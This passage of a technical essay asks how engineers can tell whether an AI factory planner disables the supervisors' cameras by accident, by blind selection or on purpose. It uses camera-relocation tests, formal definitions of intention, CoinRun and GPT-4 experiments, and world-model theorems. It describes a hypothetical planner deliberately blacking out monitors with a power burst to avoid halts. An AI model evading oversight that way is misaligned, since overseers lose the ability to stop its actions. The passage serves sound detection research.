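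Engineers can measure how the failure rate changes with more search by copying the method of Tian and colleagues, who executed a planner's current plan after every round. With a correlation of 0.3, the failure rate rises slowly. In the overdrive example, where only schedules with extremely high scores trip the cameras, it rises from 1.3% for the best of 10 schedules to 13% for the best of 100 and 74% for the best of 1,000. An engineer who saw those figures would know not to lengthen the search further, even though the correlation across ordinary schedules is close to zero.

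A rising rate rules out accident but fits the other three explanations. It can also show which ranking is responsible. A rate that rises with the number of planners that managers compare, but not with the number of schedules in each search, points to the managers' ranking of planners.

### Keeping the cameras on

To test whether an effect contributed to the planner's choice or was only correlated with it, engineers can put the cameras on a battery, secure their cables, collect new records and refit the model. The fast plan's forecast then falls from 92 units to 60, below the slow plan's 70, so the planner changes its choice, while a planner with the hand-written model does not.

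The engineers need a fair number of new runs, since each fast run makes either 100 units or none. With 25 fast runs, there is a 15% chance that the average stays above 70 by luck and the choice doesn't change. With 100 runs, the chance is under 2%.

Anyone testing for selection should also look at the forecasts, because a benefit can raise a plan's score without changing which plan the planner chooses. In the earlier variant where an uninterrupted fast run makes 130 units, blackouts add over 40 units to the fast plan's forecast, but the planner would choose the fast plan over the slow one with or without them.

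The battery must not change anything else that affects output. If it leaves more power for the machines on the shared circuit, they may run faster, and the new records will mix this gain with the effect of working cameras. An engineer can prevent this by connecting a dummy load that draws as much power as the cameras did.

The same test works for a choice among planners. If the factory's managers repeat their comparison of two settings with the cameras on battery power, supervisors halt the risky run under both settings. Each setting then yields 480 units a day, so the managers have no reason to prefer the one that had darkened the screens.

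A planner that intends to darken the screens will also change its choice once its model shows that nothing can darken them. To tell intention from contribution, the engineers have to leave the planner some way to darken the screens.

### Moving the cameras

Suppose the engineers move the cameras to their own circuit but leave the loose cable near the left press. We can compare three planners that can all use the slow plan or run the fast plan on either press. The first has the hand-written model, the second has the model fitted to past output, and the third has a model that represents the cameras, their wiring and the supervisors' halts. The third planner can also schedule a burst of power just before a fast run, which is certain to darken the screens but loses 3 units.

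| Planner | Choice before the move | Choice just after the move | Choice after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written model | Fast, right press | Fast, right press | No refit |
| Model fitted to output | Fast, right press | Fast, right press | Fast, left press |
| Model that represents the cameras | Fast, right press, with a burst | Fast, left press | Fast, left press |

When the engineers enter the new wiring into the third planner's model, the forecast for the burst plan falls from 97 units to about 58. The forecast for the left press stays at 90 because that press shakes the cable loose, so the planner switches to it before anyone has run a job with the new wiring. The other two planners have no variable for the wiring, so they keep their old plan, and the supervisors can see again.

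Moving the monitor distinguishes blind selection from pursuit. If the planner doesn't represent an effect on oversight, it won't try to restore that effect when the move stops it, because its calculations don't include the effect.

Refitting makes the planners harder to tell apart, though, because the fitted planner also ends up on the left press. This can happen quickly. If the model averages all fast runs on the right press, and it has 100 old runs averaging 92 units, about 7 typical new runs bring the average below 90. With 1,000 old runs, it takes about 67. An engineer who checked the plans a month later might see no difference between the fitted planner and the one that represents the cameras. The test should therefore come before anyone refits the model or compares planners again.

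Another sign is whether the planner adopts a plan that nobody has tried. The fitted planner needs old records in which the left press did well. It can't infer from the wiring that an untried plan will prevent halts, although it may choose one for another reason.

To show that the planner is pursuing the blackout, the engineers need to see its plan change to match the monitor's new position. A blackout that persists after the move isn't enough, because a schedule that overloads the whole building will darken the cameras on any circuit. A planner that always chooses this schedule, regardless of where the cameras are, will seem to defeat every repair.

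Repeating the move makes coincidence less likely. Suppose the factory has five circuits, a schedule can overload only one at a time, and the engineers connect the cameras to one at random each day. A planner that doesn't represent the cameras would overload their circuit on 20% of days, so its chance of doing so ten days in a row is about 1 in 10 million. A planner that represents the cameras and learns their circuit each morning could do so every day.

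### A definition of intention

The third planner's burst looks deliberate, and *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) provides a formal way to check. It starts from the idea that an agent that acts in order to cause an effect would have no reason to act if the effect were going to happen anyway.

More exactly, let a be the chosen action and O a set of outcome variables. The agent intends to affect O if O is part of some set O′ for which

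E[U | a] ≤ max E[U | a′, O′ = O′ₐ],

where the maximum is over a reference set of alternative actions a′. O′ₐ stands for the values that the outcomes in O′ would have under a. So if those outcomes were guaranteed, some alternative would be at least as good as a. The set O′ must also be minimal, which means that no smaller part of it satisfies the condition. This keeps out incidental effects. All the expectations use the agent's own beliefs and utility.

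The planner that represents the cameras scores the burst plan at 97 and the same fast plan without the burst at 92. If dark screens were guaranteed, the plan without the burst would score 100, so the planner would choose it. The blackout is therefore intended. Suppose the burst also warms the room. If the same warmth were guaranteed, the plan without the burst would still score 92, so the warmth is a side effect.

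The answer can depend on the reference set. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take another that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not work. To him, the money is worth 5, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total. If the reference set contains only not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because staying home would be worth at least 7 only if it brought both benefits. If the set contains only the other job, he intends only to impress her.

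The burst has the same structure. The planner intends only the blackout if the alternative is the fast plan without a burst, but both the blackout and the higher speed if the alternative is the slow plan. A fast run with dark screens makes 100 units, while a slow run with dark screens makes only 70 and a fast run with working cameras averages 60.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of a guaranteed effect but corrects a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an intention to affect a variable and, separately, an intention to bring about a particular value of it, which must be the best value that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that maximizes viewing time. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence.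 Under the older definition, the recommender intends this outcome but not the ordinary viewing that it causes with addictive videos.

Under the corrected definition, an agent intends an outcome only in the circumstances where causing it gives the agent a reason to act. Without a burst, supervisors stop 8 of every 100 fast runs. Adding a burst to the same plan saves those 8 runs, so the planner intends the blackout only in those runs.

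Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model. A planner whose model has no camera variable therefore can't intend a camera blackout, however often it causes one. The graphical criterion for intention, as for an instrumental control incentive, is a path from the decision through the outcome to utility.

### Reading intention from behavior

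Many AI systems have no list of variables that an engineer could inspect. For these, Ward and colleagues give a behavioral version of the definition, in which an observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that this version matches the one based on the agent's beliefs if the agent maximizes expected utility under every possible intervention and chooses its policy over an alternative only when the policy is strictly better.

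They applied the behavioral version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent continued to the end of the level, so it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin moved.

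Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 said to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

Another of their examples shows how the method can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. More plausibly, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Similarly, in the factory example, a battery that speeds up the machines would change the planner's choice for a reason unrelated to oversight.

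After the repair and the refit, the fitted factory planner uses the left press, which averages 90 units. Suppose the engineers now guarantee dark screens for every plan and refit the model again. The fast plan on the right press rises to 100 units, and the planner returns to it. Its behavior changed because the blackout no longer depended on the left press, so the planner and the refitting procedure together meet the behavioral definition, although neither represents the cameras. Whether we call this intention depends on whether we count the refitting as part of the agent. Unlike a planner that represents the cameras, this system has to collect new results after every change, and it stops adapting if engineers stop the refits.

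CoinRun agents and GPT-4 are learned systems, so these experiments don't show how a planner with a formal world model behaves. The 2026 incidents with language-model agents are also weak evidence about such planners, because those agents can represent the people and programs that evaluate them.

### What a planner must know to keep defeating a monitor

Suppose a planner keeps darkening the screens as engineers change the cameras, and adjusts its plans each time without a refit. Two sets of theorems support the conclusion that it must have some model of the monitor.

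In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision to maximize a known utility. An experimenter can alter any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant, and can choose among such alterations at random. The agent is told which alteration took place but gets no further training. If its expected utility stays within δ of the best possible under all these alterations, then in almost all environments its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does.

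The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment. If the schedule that overloads the whole building is best wherever the cameras are, for example, a planner can succeed every day without knowing anything about the cameras.

For simplicity, Richens and Everitt exclude decisions that affect utility by changing the environment. This leaves out a planner that gains output by tripping a camera's power supply. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that robust agents must learn the causal model in this case too.

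The theorems also support a prediction about planners without a model of the monitor. A planner with the hand-written model produces the same schedule wherever the cameras are. If the schedule with the highest real output depends on where the cameras are, this planner can't stay close to the best output under every arrangement. If a planner does stay close, the engineers should look for a variable that tracks the cameras indirectly, such as the current on the cameras' circuit.

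Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changing conditions with many goals. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, the agent observes all of it, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent must achieve goals with up to n steps, each with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

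√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate comes from either-or goals. In the factory, an observer could ask the agent to make 100 fast runs and to commit beforehand to making the cameras fail either at most k times or more than k times. If the cameras fail in 80% of fast runs, a good agent switches from the second goal to the first when k is near 80, so the observer can estimate the failure rate from its choices. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 6 percentage points.

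Rare events are harder to recover. If the cameras fail with a probability of 0.13%, the same bound is about 0.5 percentage points, roughly four times that probability. An agent can therefore be competent at these goals yet have learned almost nothing about a rare failure. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action.

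Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the goals and allows random choices, but Nayebi observes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the whole environment, provided that the goals refer to its real states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

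The factory planner's one goal is to make as many units as possible, and none of its tasks requires it to predict whether the cameras will fail. So if it darkens the screens every day under one fixed arrangement, that is no evidence that it represents them. If it adapts to many new arrangements without a refit, that is much stronger evidence, especially if the arrangements vary widely.

Even then, a planner can represent the cameras without intending to disable them. It might track them to keep them powered. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning. To test for intention, the engineers can make sure the screens go dark under every plan, then see whether the planner stops taking otherwise disadvantageous steps, such as the burst, to darken them.
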